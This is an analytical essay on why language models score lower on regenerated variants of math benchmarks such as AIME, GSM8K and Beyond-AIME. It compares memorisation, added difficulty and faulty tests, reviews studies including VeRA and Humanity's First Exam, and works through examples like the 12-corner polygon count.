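GSM8K scores rose slightly on VeRA's variants, by 0.9 points if Kimi K2 Thinking, whose runs look faulty, is excluded. This group of models therefore did not show the drops seen on grade-school problems in 2024. That could mean that newer models handle new values better, or that VeRA's variants were cleaner or easier than their seeds. Comparing the GSM-Symbolic and VeRA averages cannot separate these explanations because the two used different templates, but running the late-2025 models on the GSM-Symbolic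 questions would.

### Large differences between models

The average for AIME 2024 describes most of the models fairly well. Twelve of the 16 lost between 10 and 16 points. The exceptions are in this table, with two more typical models for comparison:

| Model | 2024 gap | 2024 seeds | 2024 variants | 2025 gap | 2025 seeds | 2025 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | −29.0 | 84.7% | 55.7% | −19.7 | 76.7% | 57.0% |
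| GLM-4.6 | −19.0 | 90.7% | 71.7% | −15.7 | 92.0% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5.1 high | −16.7 | 92.0% | 75.3% | −0.3 | 88.7% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −12.7 | 94.0% | 81.3% | −5.0 | 90.7% | 85.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −10.0 | 84.0% | 74.0% | −10.0 | 78.7% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | −2.7 | 48.7% | 46.0% | −9.0 | 50.7% | 41.7% |

(The gap of −0.3 comes from the unrounded scores.)

MiniMax M2 is the clearest case. It matched Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the AIME 2024 seeds but was 18 points behind on the variants. It also had the largest drop on AIME 2025, so bad luck on one contest is an unlikely explanation. Its scores on GSM8K and Beyond-AIME hardly changed, so its results do not look like the failed runs that probably affected Kimi K2 Thinking. A developer choosing between the two models for mathematical work would not have seen the 18-point gap in the original AIME scores.

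GPT-5.1 high lost 16.7 points on AIME 2024 and almost nothing on AIME 2025. The average model also lost 7.1 points more on 2024 than on 2025, so GPT-5.1 high's difference between the two years is about nine points larger than average. Chance could be enough to explain those nine points, without anything unusual in how OpenAI trained the model. If random variation in a model's answers gives each loss a standard error of up to 4 points, the difference between two losses has a standard error of up to 5.7. At 5.7, the most extreme of 16 models with the same true difference would typically be about ten points from the average.

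A model's drop in one year is generally a poor guide to its drop in the other. The correlation between the two drops is 0.47 across all 16 models, but about zero without MiniMax M2. GLM-4.6 had the second-largest drop in both years, but GPT-5.1 high and GPT-5.1-chat-latest, which had opposite patterns, offset its effect on the correlation. The data support calling MiniMax M2, and perhaps GLM-4.6, unusually sensitive to new AIME variants, but not ranking all 16 models by brittleness.

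The variants also changed the models' order, as these moves show:

- GLM-4.6 fell from a tie for fourth to twelfth on AIME 2024, and from first to seventh on AIME 2025.
- GPT-5.1 high rose from fifth to first on AIME 2025.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from thirteenth to eighth on AIME 2024, although it lost ten points.
- MiniMax M2 fell only two places on AIME 2024, from twelfth to fourteenth, in spite of its 29-point loss.

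The last two moves show that a change in rank is a poor measure of the size of a drop. On the AIME 2024 variants, the models in fourth to twelfth place were within 3.7 points of each other, or 11 answers out of 300, so a small extra loss could move a model down several places. MiniMax M2 was already near the bottom, where the differences between models were much larger. The overall order was fairly stable, with rank correlations between seeds and variants of 0.81 for AIME 2024, 0.88 for AIME 2025 and 0.87 for Beyond-AIME.

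### Easy questions, sixteen answers

The models in VeRA's comparison are now about a year old. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, tested 18 models of the current generation, but on very different questions. Its 544 elementary prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, were meant to measure how reliably a model solves tasks that almost anyone can do.

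The prompts form 136 families of four. The researchers wrote a new seed prompt for each family to test a single skill. The other three prompts change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Seventy-nine families use images and 57 use only text (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

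These families keep the logic of the seed, as VeRA's do, but comparing their members measures whether a model succeeds every time rather than how much a published list of questions inflates its score. All the seeds were new when the researchers wrote them, so no family has a well-known original that could give a model an advantage.

Each family has four prompts, and a model answers each prompt four times. It gets credit for the family only if all 16 answers are correct. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, but they got credit for only 85.8% of families on average. Their scores ranged from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

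A drop from 97% to 85.8% may look like evidence that small changes in a question confuse the models. But with independent, equally likely errors, the chance of 16 correct answers is only p¹⁶:

| Accuracy on one attempt | All 16 correct, if errors are independent |
|---|---|
| 96% | 52% |
| 97% | 61% |
| 98% | 72% |

The measured average of 85.8% is far above all three. The best models are therefore much more consistent than their single-attempt scores would predict if errors were independent, and their errors cluster in a small number of families. If the rule required only four correct answers, one per prompt, the same result would suggest that errors were scattered at random.

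GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of prompts correctly, an average of 0.35 errors per family of 16, and made at least one error in 7.6% of families, so each failed family contained about 4.6 wrong answers on average. If errors were independent, that average would be about 1.2. The model's errors therefore seem to be concentrated in a few families, with almost none in the rest.

The weakest model, which scored 18.6%, could still answer most prompts correctly on a single attempt. A model that answered 90% of prompts correctly, with independent errors, would get almost exactly that score. Errors tend to cluster, so the weakest model's true single-attempt accuracy is probably below 90%.

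Kelly and colleagues also report the Family Reliability Gap, the difference between the share of families that a model can solve with up to four tries and the share it solves every time. It ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. The five best models all solved every family at least once in four tries, which the researchers take as a sign that the models have the ability but use it inconsistently. That is plausible for the top models, but some of the weaker models' successes may be lucky guesses. A model that is unsure whether a picture contains four mugs or five, and guesses at random each time, has a 94% chance of being right at least once in four tries.

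The failure rates do not show how often models get everyday questions wrong, because the researchers selected questions that models fail. They kept a seed only if at least one of five earlier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, failed it at least once in four attempts. They also looked for questions that would seem absurd to fail. Models would almost certainly score higher on a random sample of equally simple questions.

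The human comparison is incomplete too. At least three of four human raters answered each seed correctly, and according to Faisal, the raters were right 90.8% of the time on a single attempt. The best models scored higher. Nobody appears to have asked the raters to answer the same family 16 times, so there is no human figure to compare with the 85.8%. Because people get bored and miscount, a rater who had to get every answer right might do worse than the models.

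Across the models, 73% of wrong answers were mistakes of visual perception, such as misjudging a position or direction (31%) or miscounting objects (23%). Images appear in 58% of the prompts. If all the perception errors came from those prompts, a prompt with an image was about twice as likely to get a wrong answer as one without. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. The perception errors limit any comparison with the AIME results, because a model that misreads a neon sign can fail a family without any weakness in reasoning.

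Humanity's First Exam also has no generator to produce replacement questions. Google DeepMind has published 112 of the 544 prompts and keeps the other 432 private. It is running a public competition until 15 December 2026 to find new questions, with $50,000 in prizes for everyday questions that current models get wrong.

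## Why scores fall: familiarity, difficulty and faulty tests

Models scored 14 points lower on variants of AIME 2024 than on the original problems, and familiarity with the originals is only one possible cause. The new values may make the questions harder, the questions or answer keys may contain mistakes, or something may have gone wrong while a script ran or marked the models. Each cause leaves different traces:

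| Explanation | What it predicts | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with the seeds | Larger drops on widely circulated questions, and none on questions that no model could have seen | Make variants of questions published after the models' training ended |
| Harder values or longer calculations | People, and models that have never seen the seeds, also do worse on the variants | Give both versions to new solvers |
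| Unclear wording or wrong answer keys | Many models give the same "wrong" answer to the same variant | Have experts solve the variants without seeing the key |
| Failed runs or faulty marking | Empty, cut-off or wrongly marked replies, and scores that change when the test is repeated | Read the replies and run the test again |

Several of these causes can act at once, so the practical question is how much of a drop each one accounts for.

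### Failed runs and unclear questions

Failed runs are the easiest cause to check, because they show up in the replies. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) re-tested 20 freely downloadable models on the GSM-Symbolic questions. When they changed the layout of the prompt, Meta's Llama 3 8B left many answers empty and its accuracy fell sharply, a drop that someone who saw only the score would have blamed on the model's mathematics.

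Failures like this may explain the odd scores of Kimi K2 Thinking, but they probably didn't cause the AIME 2024 drop, where all 16 models lost points and 12 of them lost 10 to 16 points. One failure that could affect every model is reaching the length limit before giving an answer, which may happen more often if the variants need longer solutions. Counting the unfinished replies would show how often this happened.

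Wrong answer keys are also unlikely to explain much of the AIME drop, since experts accepted every variant they audited. In other tests, though, unclear wording may have lowered scores a lot. When Mirzadeh and colleagues added a supposedly irrelevant clause to their grade-school questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. These questions are not strictly variants, because they contain extra information, but they show how much wording can affect scores.

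*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated that test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original questions were not public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 questions, and scores fell about as much as before. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the clauses to be irrelevant. On those 117 questions, the models' scores fell by 0 to 2 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

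Some of the rejected clauses could change the answer, such as one about three baskets that turned out to be worth two points instead of three. Others look harmless to a careful reader, such as one that gives last month's price. If GPT-5.5 rejected clauses because they confuse language models, the filter removed questions that expose a real weakness along with the bad ones. Claude Opus 4.6, a more lenient judge, kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, but the drops on its selection were also indistinguishable from zero. Unclear wording is therefore a likely cause of most of the original drop, although people would judge ambiguity better than either model.

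### The case for familiarity

Cheng and colleagues describe their AIME results as "the signature of familiarity", and they have a good case. Their best evidence is that scores barely changed on Beyond-AIME, which is also hard and was rewritten with the same pipeline, but is less widely used. Scores fell 13.2 points more on AIME 2024 than on Beyond-AIME (95% interval over models, 9.9 to 16.4), and all 16 models showed this pattern. If rewriting contest problems generally made them worse or harder, Beyond-AIME scores should have fallen too.

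The age of the problems is also consistent with familiarity. AIME 2024 had been in circulation a year longer than AIME 2025, and its drop was twice as large. The teacher rewrote both years to a similar degree. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average edit size was 0.28 for 2024 and 0.30 for 2025, and the two distributions did not differ significantly (p = 0.51). The 2024 drop was also about twice as large with each of the two other teachers.

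Any rival explanation must account for why new values would make AIME 2024 much harder, AIME 2025 somewhat harder and Beyond-AIME hardly harder, whichever model writes the variants. The familiarity explanation requires only the assumption that models have had more exposure to older and more popular problems.

### What the controls rule out

GSM8K adds little to this argument, because recall can't add much to scores near 95%. Recalling 48% of the seeds, enough to explain the whole AIME 2024 drop, would add only 0.48 × 4.8 = 2.3 points on GSM8K by the formula f(1 − c). Cleaner wording in the variants could hide an effect that small. Difficulty drift should also cause little drop, since new numbers rarely make a few steps of arithmetic much harder for a strong model. The GSM8K result mainly shows that the pipeline doesn't spoil simple questions.

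Beyond-AIME is a much stronger control. Models score about 57% on its variants, so recalling 48% of its seeds would raise their scores on the seeds by about 20 points, but the measured difference was one point. The result is also evidence against variants being generally harder than their seeds. On AIME 2024, the average score fell by about 17% of its original value, and the same proportional drop on Beyond-AIME would be almost ten points.

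ByteDance published Beyond-AIME and trained three of the 16 models, so those three might have had an advantage on the original problems. There is no sign of this, since their scores fell by only 0.1 points on average, compared with about 1.2 for the other 13.

Beyond-AIME problems may still respond differently to new values than AIME problems do. GPT-5 found no working specification for 11 of the 100 Beyond-AIME seeds, and new values may cause the most trouble in those problems. AIME examiners also choose convenient values, because contestants must solve 15 problems by hand in three hours, with answers below 1,000. Randomly drawn values can be less convenient. If Beyond-AIME's original values were less convenient than the AIME's, replacing them would add less difficulty.

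The comparison between the two AIME years is weaker because each year has only 30 families, so a single family accounts for 3.3 points of the average. If new values made two of the 2024 problems so much harder that models solved the seeds but failed every variant, the 2024 average would fall by 6.7 points, nearly the whole 7.1-point difference between the years.

Changing the teacher would not remove such a difference, because if larger numbers add casework to a problem, they do so whoever writes the variants.

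Breaking scores down by family would help separate drift from familiarity. Drift should lower scores mainly in families whose new values add work, while familiarity should also lower them in families whose variants are no harder than the seed. Familiarity probably caused part of the AIME 2024 drop, but how much is not yet known.

### A harder polygon and an easier grid

Cheng and colleagues print two failures in full, both on variants of AIME 2024 problems. One variant is based on the octagon problem, in which a rotation has to move every blue corner to a place that was red. Gemini 3 Pro solved the original but failed the variant, which has 12 corners.

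Counting the cases shows how much harder the variant is. A rotation fails if it moves a blue corner to a place that was already blue. Three blue corners form six ordered pairs, and each pair rules out one rotation. An octagon has seven rotations that move it, so at least one always works. Every colouring with up to three blue corners therefore qualifies, which gives 1 + 8 + 28 + 56 = 93. Colourings with five or more blue corners all fail because there are too few red places, so only those with exactly four need casework.

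With 12 corners, colourings with up to three blue corners still qualify automatically, but four, five and six all need casework:

| Blue corners | Octagon: colourings that qualify | 12 corners: colourings that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 93 (all) | 299 (all) |
| 4 | 22 of 70 | 447 of 495 |
| 5 | 0 | 276 of 792 |
| 6 | 0 | 72 of 924 |
| Total | 115 of 256 | 1,094 of 4,096 |

The answer is the numerator plus the denominator in lowest terms, which gives 115 + 256 = 371 for the octagon and 547 + 2,048 = 2,595 for 12 corners.

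The variant also requires new arguments, because someone who reasons case by case has to work out two cases that don't arise with the octagon. Four blue corners are exactly half of an octagon, so the rotation has to swap the two colours completely, which makes the 22 colourings fairly easy to find. With 12 corners, the same shortcut works for six blue corners but not for four or five, because they don't fill all the red places.

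Gemini 3 Pro counted correctly up to four blue corners and went wrong at five. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the model reused the seed's solution outside its range, but its answer suggests an ordinary counting mistake. If the model had stopped at four, as the octagon's solution does, it would have counted 299 + 447 = 746 colourings and answered 2,421. It answered 2,685, which corresponds to 637/2,048, or 1,274 colourings, so it went past four and counted 180 colourings too many. Having seen the octagon problem before may have helped the model solve it, but a solver who had seen neither problem could easily solve the octagon and make this mistake on the variant.

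Difficulty can't explain the other failure. DeepSeek V3.2 solved the chip problem on a 5 × 5 grid but failed the 1 × 2 variant. Each of the two cells can be empty, red or purple, so there are only nine arrangements to check. The correct answer is 2, but the model answered 5.

On one reading of the rules, 5 is the answer for a 2 × 2 grid with the same chips, so the mistake supports Cheng and colleagues' diagnosis that the model treated the grid as square. But it doesn't prove that the model had memorized this problem. Many grid puzzles are square, and a model that tends to treat grids as square could make the same mistake without exposure to the seed.

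Two examples can't show what usually goes wrong. Of the 16 models' 4,800 answers to the AIME 2024 variants, about 1,430 were wrong. A tester could sort these automatically by calculating the answers that particular mistakes would produce. An answer of 468 to the triangle problem with new radii would strongly suggest recall, and 2,421 in the polygon problem would suggest a copied case limit. If few wrong answers matched the calculated ones, ordinary errors on harder questions would be the better explanation.

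The same two problems show why edit size is a poor measure of difficulty. The numerical part of VeRA's edit score is the average over all slots of

min(1, |new value − seed value| / max(|seed value|, 1))

Increasing the polygon's corners from 8 to 12 is a relative change of 4/8 = 0.5. In the chip problem, the grid's sides and the two supplies of chips change from 5, 5, 25 and 25 to 1, 2, 4 and 3. These are relative changes of 0.8, 0.6, 0.84 and 0.88, which average 0.78. The chip variant has the larger numerical change but is far easier than its seed, while the polygon variant is harder than its seed. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a bigger edit doesn't necessarily make a question harder. The scores of 0.28 and 0.30 therefore don't show whether the 2024 variants became harder than the 2025 ones.

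### What exam developers do about it

People who write school and university exams have generated questions from templates for more than twenty years and have faced the same problem. They call the method automatic item generation, and Gierl and Lai (2025) compare the template to a mould. Specialists distinguish radicals, which change a question's difficulty, from incidentals, which should not. In the polygon problem, the number of corners is a radical and the colour names are presumably incidentals. A VeRA specification lists the type and range of each slot but not which slots affect difficulty.

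Exam developers can test their guesses about radicals and incidentals by giving questions to people. Sonnleitner, Bernard and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Cognitive Item Models for Fair and Theory-Grounded Automatic Item Generation*, did this in Luxembourg with 48 templates, 612 generated questions and 35,058 primary-school pupils. Random samples of pupils answered a booklet of generated questions in addition to the regular national test, which gave the researchers a common scale for comparing questions from different booklets.

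For each template, the researchers compared two statistical models. One gave every question its own difficulty, while the other gave a single difficulty to all questions with the same features. If the simpler model fitted about as well, questions with the same features were interchangeable. On average across templates, they could group 82% of the number questions this way, but only 65% of the geometry questions. One geometry template produced 48 questions that they couldn't group at all.

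As the researchers expected, larger number ranges, carrying and borrowing changed the difficulty in several templates. The pictures and stories often changed it too, which they had not expected. For number questions, context affected difficulty in six of seven templates in grade 1, seven of eight in grade 3 and two of eight in grade 5. A new story with the same numbers may therefore change how hard a question is.

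Some radicals also stopped affecting difficulty as pupils got older. Carrying, for example, made sums harder in grade 3 but had no significant effect in grade 5, probably because the older pupils had practised it so much. Whether a feature is a radical depends on who is answering the question, so results from people may not transfer directly to language models.

Generated questions can work well in real exams. *A Feasibility Study of On-the-Fly Item Generation in Adaptive Testing* compared scores on the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate study, with scores on an experimental test whose questions a computer generated as people took it. The two scores agreed about as closely as two GRE scores from the same person normally do. In simulations, differences between questions from the same template made scores less precise but didn't make them too high or too low on average.

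That reassurance doesn't apply to the seed-to-variant gap. Everyone who takes such an exam gets questions from the same generators, so harder and easier ones tend to balance out. The gap is the difference between scores on a seed, whose values a person chose, and scores on variants, whose values a generator produced. If people choose convenient values and the generator doesn't, the variants will be harder on average, and drawing more of them won't correct the difference. A tester would need to estimate the average change in difficulty from the seed and how much that change varies between variants. *A Framework for the Pre-Calibration of Automatically Generated Items* describes a statistical model, with mean and variance terms, that uses people's answers to assess the quality of a generation process.

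### Larger numbers in grade-school problems

GSM-Symbolic gives the clearest example of a generator whose values were less convenient than the originals. In ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) examined the template that Mirzadeh and colleagues had printed as an example. It asks how many bouncy balls a child has, given the total number of toys and the numbers of the other kinds:

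| Quantity | Original value | Range in the template |
|---|---|---|
| Building blocks | 31 | 5 to 100 |
| Stuffed animals | 8 | 5 to 100 |
| Stacking rings | 9 | 5 to 100 |
| Bouncy balls (the answer) | 14 | 85 to 200 |
| All toys | 62 | 100 to 500 |

The template can't produce the original question, because the question's total and answer are both below the template's ranges. To estimate the effect, Ivanova and colleagues measured how reliably two small models add numbers of different lengths. They calculated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three steps of this question right 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's actual drop of 5.9 points on GSM-Symbolic. For Llama 3 8B, the calculated difference was only 0.8 points.

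This is one template out of 100, and the estimate for Phi-3.5-mini is probably too pessimistic. The model's actual score on all the new questions was also 82.1%, so if every template were like this one, arithmetic slips would account for all its errors and none would come from mistakes in method.

Ivanova and colleagues also tested each of the 25 models separately. Three did significantly worse on the new questions and one did significantly better. The other 21 may still have been affected, but the original set's 100 questions are too few to detect small drops reliably. If a model is right 85% of the time, its score on 100 questions has a standard error of 3.6 points, so this test would usually miss a real drop of five points.

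Długosz and colleagues had the answers to individual questions, so they could use a more sensitive test that compares each original with its own variants. Of the 20 models, eight showed a significant change. The new questions also contained larger numbers than the originals overall. To allow for this, the researchers calculated the total size of the numbers in each question:

γ = sum of log₁₀(n) over all whole numbers n in the question

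The original toy question uses the numbers 31, 8, 9 and 62 and has a γ of 5.1. A variant with 60 blocks, 40 animals, 50 rings and 300 toys has a γ of 7.6. After the researchers took γ into account, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models. Number size therefore explains part of the drop, but the remaining effect in those four models may not be zero.

They also asked the models to write short programs, so that a computer would do the arithmetic. The score difference between originals and variants then disappeared for Phi-2, which suggests its problem was calculation. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, the researchers found no explanation other than patterns learnt in training. So models seem to have lost points on the same benchmark for different reasons.

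In *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025) deliberately changed the size of the numbers in 100 GSM8K questions. Their generator, GSM-Ranges, replaces the numbers at six levels. At the lowest level, each new number has as many digits as the old one, and at the highest, the new numbers are between one million and ten million. The generator enlarges only one side of a multiplication to keep the answers manageable.

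To separate mistakes in method from slips in arithmetic or copying, the researchers had GPT-4o translate each wrong solution into a program that followed the same steps. If the program gave the right answer, the method was sound and the error was a slip. They checked 200 of these classifications by hand and found 197 correct. The table gives the share of answers with each kind of error:

| Model | Wrong method, same digits | Wrong method, millions | Slips, same digits | Slips, millions |
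|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.3% | 38.5% | 3.6% | 37.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.5% | 17.3% | 0.5% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4o | 5.1% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 5.2% |
| o3-mini | 5% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

Large numbers made weaker models choose the wrong method more often, even though the correct method had not changed. Choosing the wrong method is therefore not good evidence of familiarity on its own. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, was almost unaffected, though it was tested on only 100 questions per level. If late-2025 models are similar, large numbers alone probably don't explain their drop on AIME variants, and extra casework is a more likely source of difficulty.

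o3-mini's answers got longer on the variants even when its accuracy stayed the same. They averaged 253 tokens (the pieces of text that models process) on the original questions, 288 on variants with the same number of digits, and 580 on variants with numbers in the millions. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that the model may have needed less reasoning on the originals because it had seen them. But replacing a number with another of the same length can also make the arithmetic harder, for example by turning 20 into 37. Answer length could still be a useful measure when accuracy is near 100%, provided testers also measure it on questions the model can't have seen.

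### Tests that could settle the question

Cheng and colleagues propose making variants of two contests, an older one and one published after every model's training ended. Scores should fall only on the older contest if familiarity explains the drop, but on both if the variants' values make the problems harder. The AIME takes place every February, and all 16 models they tested were available by late 2025, so the 2026 problems are new to those versions. With 30 problems and a spread of 30 points between problem families, the uncertainty would be about 11 points in either direction. Using four new contests of that size would halve it.

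Existing scores may allow a smaller version of this test. All 16 models lost points on AIME 2025, which took place in February 2025. If a model's training data ended before then, familiarity with the problems can't explain its drop. Comparing the models' training cutoffs with their drops would show whether the models that couldn't have seen the problems lost fewer points.

Another approach is to match seeds and variants by difficulty. Matching them by how often a few models solve them would risk regression to the mean, so it is safer to use a feature of the problem itself, such as the number of cases in the polygon problem. For a hexagon or an octagon, only one number of blue corners needs casework. For a polygon with 10 corners, two numbers do, and for one with 12, three do. If difficulty explains the failures, accuracy should fall gradually as the number of corners rises. If models do better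 on the octagon than on the hexagon, which is smaller and needs no more cases, familiarity is the more likely explanation. The answer program can label all these variants, so the main work is running the models.

People could also attempt the problems, with each person randomly assigned either the seed or a variant from each family. They would need to be new to the problems, which rules out many keen contest students. If solvers are right about half the time and differences between families are small, 390 answers to seeds and 390 to variants would give an 80% chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point difference in accuracy. At the contest's pace of 12 minutes per problem, collecting these answers would take about 156 hours of solving time.

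A large drop among these solvers would show that the variants are harder for people, but not necessarily by the same amount for models. Multiplying seven-digit numbers by hand is slow and error-prone, while o3-mini made almost no errors with numbers of that size. Giving the same questions to models trained before the contest would show how much of the human drop carries over to them.

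## Making questions harder on purpose

Fresh variants can remove the advantage of familiarity, but a model that has mastered a computation scores about as high on every new draw. On GSM8K, every model that Cheng and colleagues tested scored between 94.8% and 97.1% on the variants, except Kimi K2 Thinking, whose runs look faulty. New values lowered scores on AIME 2024, but a second draw from the same families would remove no further advantage. Hardened variants are meant to restore the difficulty by changing the computation.

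### How VeRA changes a question

VeRA's teacher can make a seed harder by adding a step. In the apple problem, for example, Mei gives away k of her n apples and then buys m more, so the answer program returns n − k + m instead of n − k. The teacher can also tighten the conditions on the values, move the generator to a different range, or turn a special condition into a parameter.

The triangle problem shows how a condition becomes a parameter. In the hardened template, a variable angle θ replaces the right angle between IA and OI. The cosine rule then gives a quadratic equation for IA, and the solver needs its positive root:

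IA = OI cos θ + √(R² − OI² sin² θ)

The answer is then IA² + 4Rr, which simplifies to 6Rr at 90°. For R = 38, r = 10 and θ = 75°, the answer is 1,235.94 + 1,520 = 2,755.94. The change adds algebra and an untidy decimal, but someone who understood the seed needs no new idea to solve the variant.

Moving the generator to a new range can make a question harder without changing the answer program. Cheng and colleagues count the 12-corner polygon as an ordinary variant of the octagon problem, although it needs more casework. A teacher trying to make the octagon problem harder could have produced the same question, so the line between ordinary and hardened variants depends partly on the teacher's goal.

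The pipeline collects up to five hardened candidates per seed. For a harder set, it builds a separate pool of up to five, and GPT-5 picks the one it predicts will be hardest, before any model has attempted the candidates. GPT-5 also writes the questions and judges their answers.

### Why the writer need not solve the question

The teacher writes a program that finds the answer. For the 12-corner polygon, a short loop can try all 4,096 colourings and test every rotation. GPT-5 can write that loop without knowing that 1,094 colourings qualify. A model that answers by reasoning alone has to count them by casework, where one mistake makes the total wrong.

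GPT-5 therefore fails some of its own questions. It scored 78.6% on the selected questions from AIME 2024 II and 70.6% on those from Beyond-AIME. Both scores are from before the experts repaired the questions, so faulty questions may explain some of its failures.

GPT-5 may still have had an advantage because it wrote the questions. Its score rose by 9.6 points from the Beyond-AIME seeds to their hardened variants, more than any other model's, while the average of the other 15 barely changed. The answer judge may have caused this by approving the questions that GPT-5 handles best. However, on AIME problems from 1983 to 2001, GPT-5 lost about as many points as the average model.

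Much of this difficulty also depends on the tested model not being able to run code. Cheng and colleagues say they gave the models a reasoning prompt, and they mention no code tools. A model with such tools could write and run the same loop as the teacher.

### What happened to the scores

Cheng and colleagues hardened 14 problems from AIME 2024 II, 265 older AIME problems, the 100 Beyond-AIME problems and AMO-Bench, a set of 50 olympiad problems whose creators kept those that strong models found difficult. The table gives the average score of the 16 models:

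| Source | Seeds | Hardened variants | Selected as hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 1983–2001 | 89.8% | 73.6% | not built |
| AIME 2024 II | 84.91% | 68.71% | 58.57% |
| Beyond-AIME | 58.34% | 59.45% | 55.02% |
| AMO-Bench | 31.75% | 44.56% | 40.16% |

(The hardened score for 1983–2001 comes from questions that experts had not yet repaired. The other hardened scores come from audited sets.)

Scores fell by about 16 points on the two saturated sources. They hardly changed on Beyond-AIME, and AMO-Bench became almost 13 points easier.

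The changed computation may explain little of the fall on AIME 2024 II. Ordinary variants had already lowered the average on the full AIME 2024 to 70.25%, less than two points above the average on the hardened variants. The two sets differ, since the full AIME 2024 set has 30 problems and the hardened set has 14, but Beyond-AIME also suggests that the changed computation added little difficulty. New values made little difference there, and the hardened variants were slightly easier than their seeds.

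Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that freshness accounts for part of the fall in scores. Their selection step is better evidence of added difficulty, because the selected and unselected questions were equally new to every model. On AIME 2024 II, models scored 10.1 points lower on the selected questions than on the unselected ones. The gap was 4.4 points on both Beyond-AIME and AMO-Bench.

The 10.1-point difference depends heavily on the three questions, out of 14 selected, that experts repaired. No model solved any of them before or after the repair, so no score exceeded 11/14, or 78.6%. GPT-5 scored exactly that, so it must have answered the other 11 correctly on all five attempts.

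The 16 models averaged 74.5% on those 11 questions, higher than their 68.71% on the unselected variants. The comparison is a little unfair, because the unselected set may include unsolved questions too. The three questions may be very hard, or their answers may still be wrong, and a worked solution to each would show which. The smaller differences on Beyond-AIME and AMO-Bench are better evidence that the judge can recognise a harder question, because they come from 93 and 44 selected questions respectively.

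The judge's choices are probably far from the best possible. In five random draws from a bell curve, the lowest value is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. If accuracy on a seed's five candidates had a standard deviation of 20 points, a perfect judge would lower scores by about 23 points, compared with GPT-5's 4.4 on Beyond-AIME. The 20 points are an assumption, but the actual spread could be measured, because the models have already answered every candidate in the unselected pool. GPT-5 could also rank those candidates, and comparing its rankings with the models' answers would show how well it predicts difficulty.

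Lower scores also don't guarantee that a test separates models better. On the AIME problems from 1983 to 2001, 13 models scored at least 90% on the seeds, and none reached that score on the hardened variants. But the top four were within 1.2 points of each other on the seeds and within 1.1 points on the hardened variants. On AIME 2024 II, the spread among the top four grew from 1.4 points to 11.5 on the selected questions, but there were only 14 of these, and 11.5 points is a difference of eight answers out of 70.

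### The 57% level

Cheng and colleagues fitted a straight line to the average scores from the four sources:

hardened score ≈ 30 + 0.47 × seed score

The two scores are equal at 30/(1 − 0.47), or about 57%. On this line, sources with seed scores above 57% become harder and those with scores below it become easier. Cheng and colleagues call 57% the pipeline's "certifiable difficulty level". On a similar line for the selected questions, based on three sources, the two scores are equal at 47.5%.

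If the same line applied to every round of hardening, the score on a source that started at 85% would fall to about 70%, then 63%, then 60%. Cheng and colleagues report only one round, so it is unknown whether scores would level off like this.

Four points are very few for fitting a line. Refitting with any one source left out keeps the crossing between 56% and 60%, so the figure is at least stable for these sources. But any line with a slope between 0 and 1 crosses the line of equal scores somewhere, and the slope would be shallow if hardened questions inherit only part of their seeds' difficulty. The level also depends on which models are tested, since stronger models would score above 57% on the same questions.

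Cheng and colleagues give three possible reasons why AMO-Bench became easier. Its creators selected problems that strong models failed, so regression to the mean would make replacements easier. The answer program must compute each answer, which favours versions small enough to solve by trying every case. The answer judge passes only questions whose answers it can distinguish from nearby wrong ones.

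Testing models on ordinary variants of AMO-Bench would help to separate these causes. If scores on those also rose well above 32%, a likely reason would be how its creators chose the problems, because the variants would not have been hardened.

Some evidence suggests that the judge limits how hard the questions can be. It rejected 44% of the Beyond-AIME candidates, some of them by mistake. In the separate debate study, a single GPT-5.2 judge rejected 48% of the correct answers to 58 hard competition problems. A debate among five copies of the model still rejected 36%.

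As with the filter for GPQA-Diamond, mistakes like these could remove mostly hard questions. Suppose half of the candidates are moderate questions that models solve 70% of the time, and half are very hard ones that they solve 20% of the time, so the average score is 45%. Suppose also that every answer is correct, and that the judge recognises this 90% of the time on a moderate question but only 10% of the time on a very hard one. If it always rejects the altered answers, about 99% of the moderate questions and 19% of the very hard ones pass. The judge therefore rejects 41% of the candidates, all of which had correct answers, and the average score on the rest is 62%.

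### Changing the solution before the question

Other projects also start from existing questions but edit the solution first and then write the question to match. In *RE-IMAGINE*, Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) translate a question into code, change the code, and describe the change in words. They control difficulty through three levels. "Observe" is the original question. "Mutate" gives it new values or adds irrelevant information. "Imagine" adds a statement that revises information given earlier in the question.

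In one GSM8K problem, ducks lay 16 eggs, their owner eats 3 and bakes with 4, and she sells the rest for $2 each, earning $18. An "imagine" version might end with an instruction to assume that she bakes with 6 eggs instead. The answer is then $14, and a model that solves only the original problem gets it wrong.

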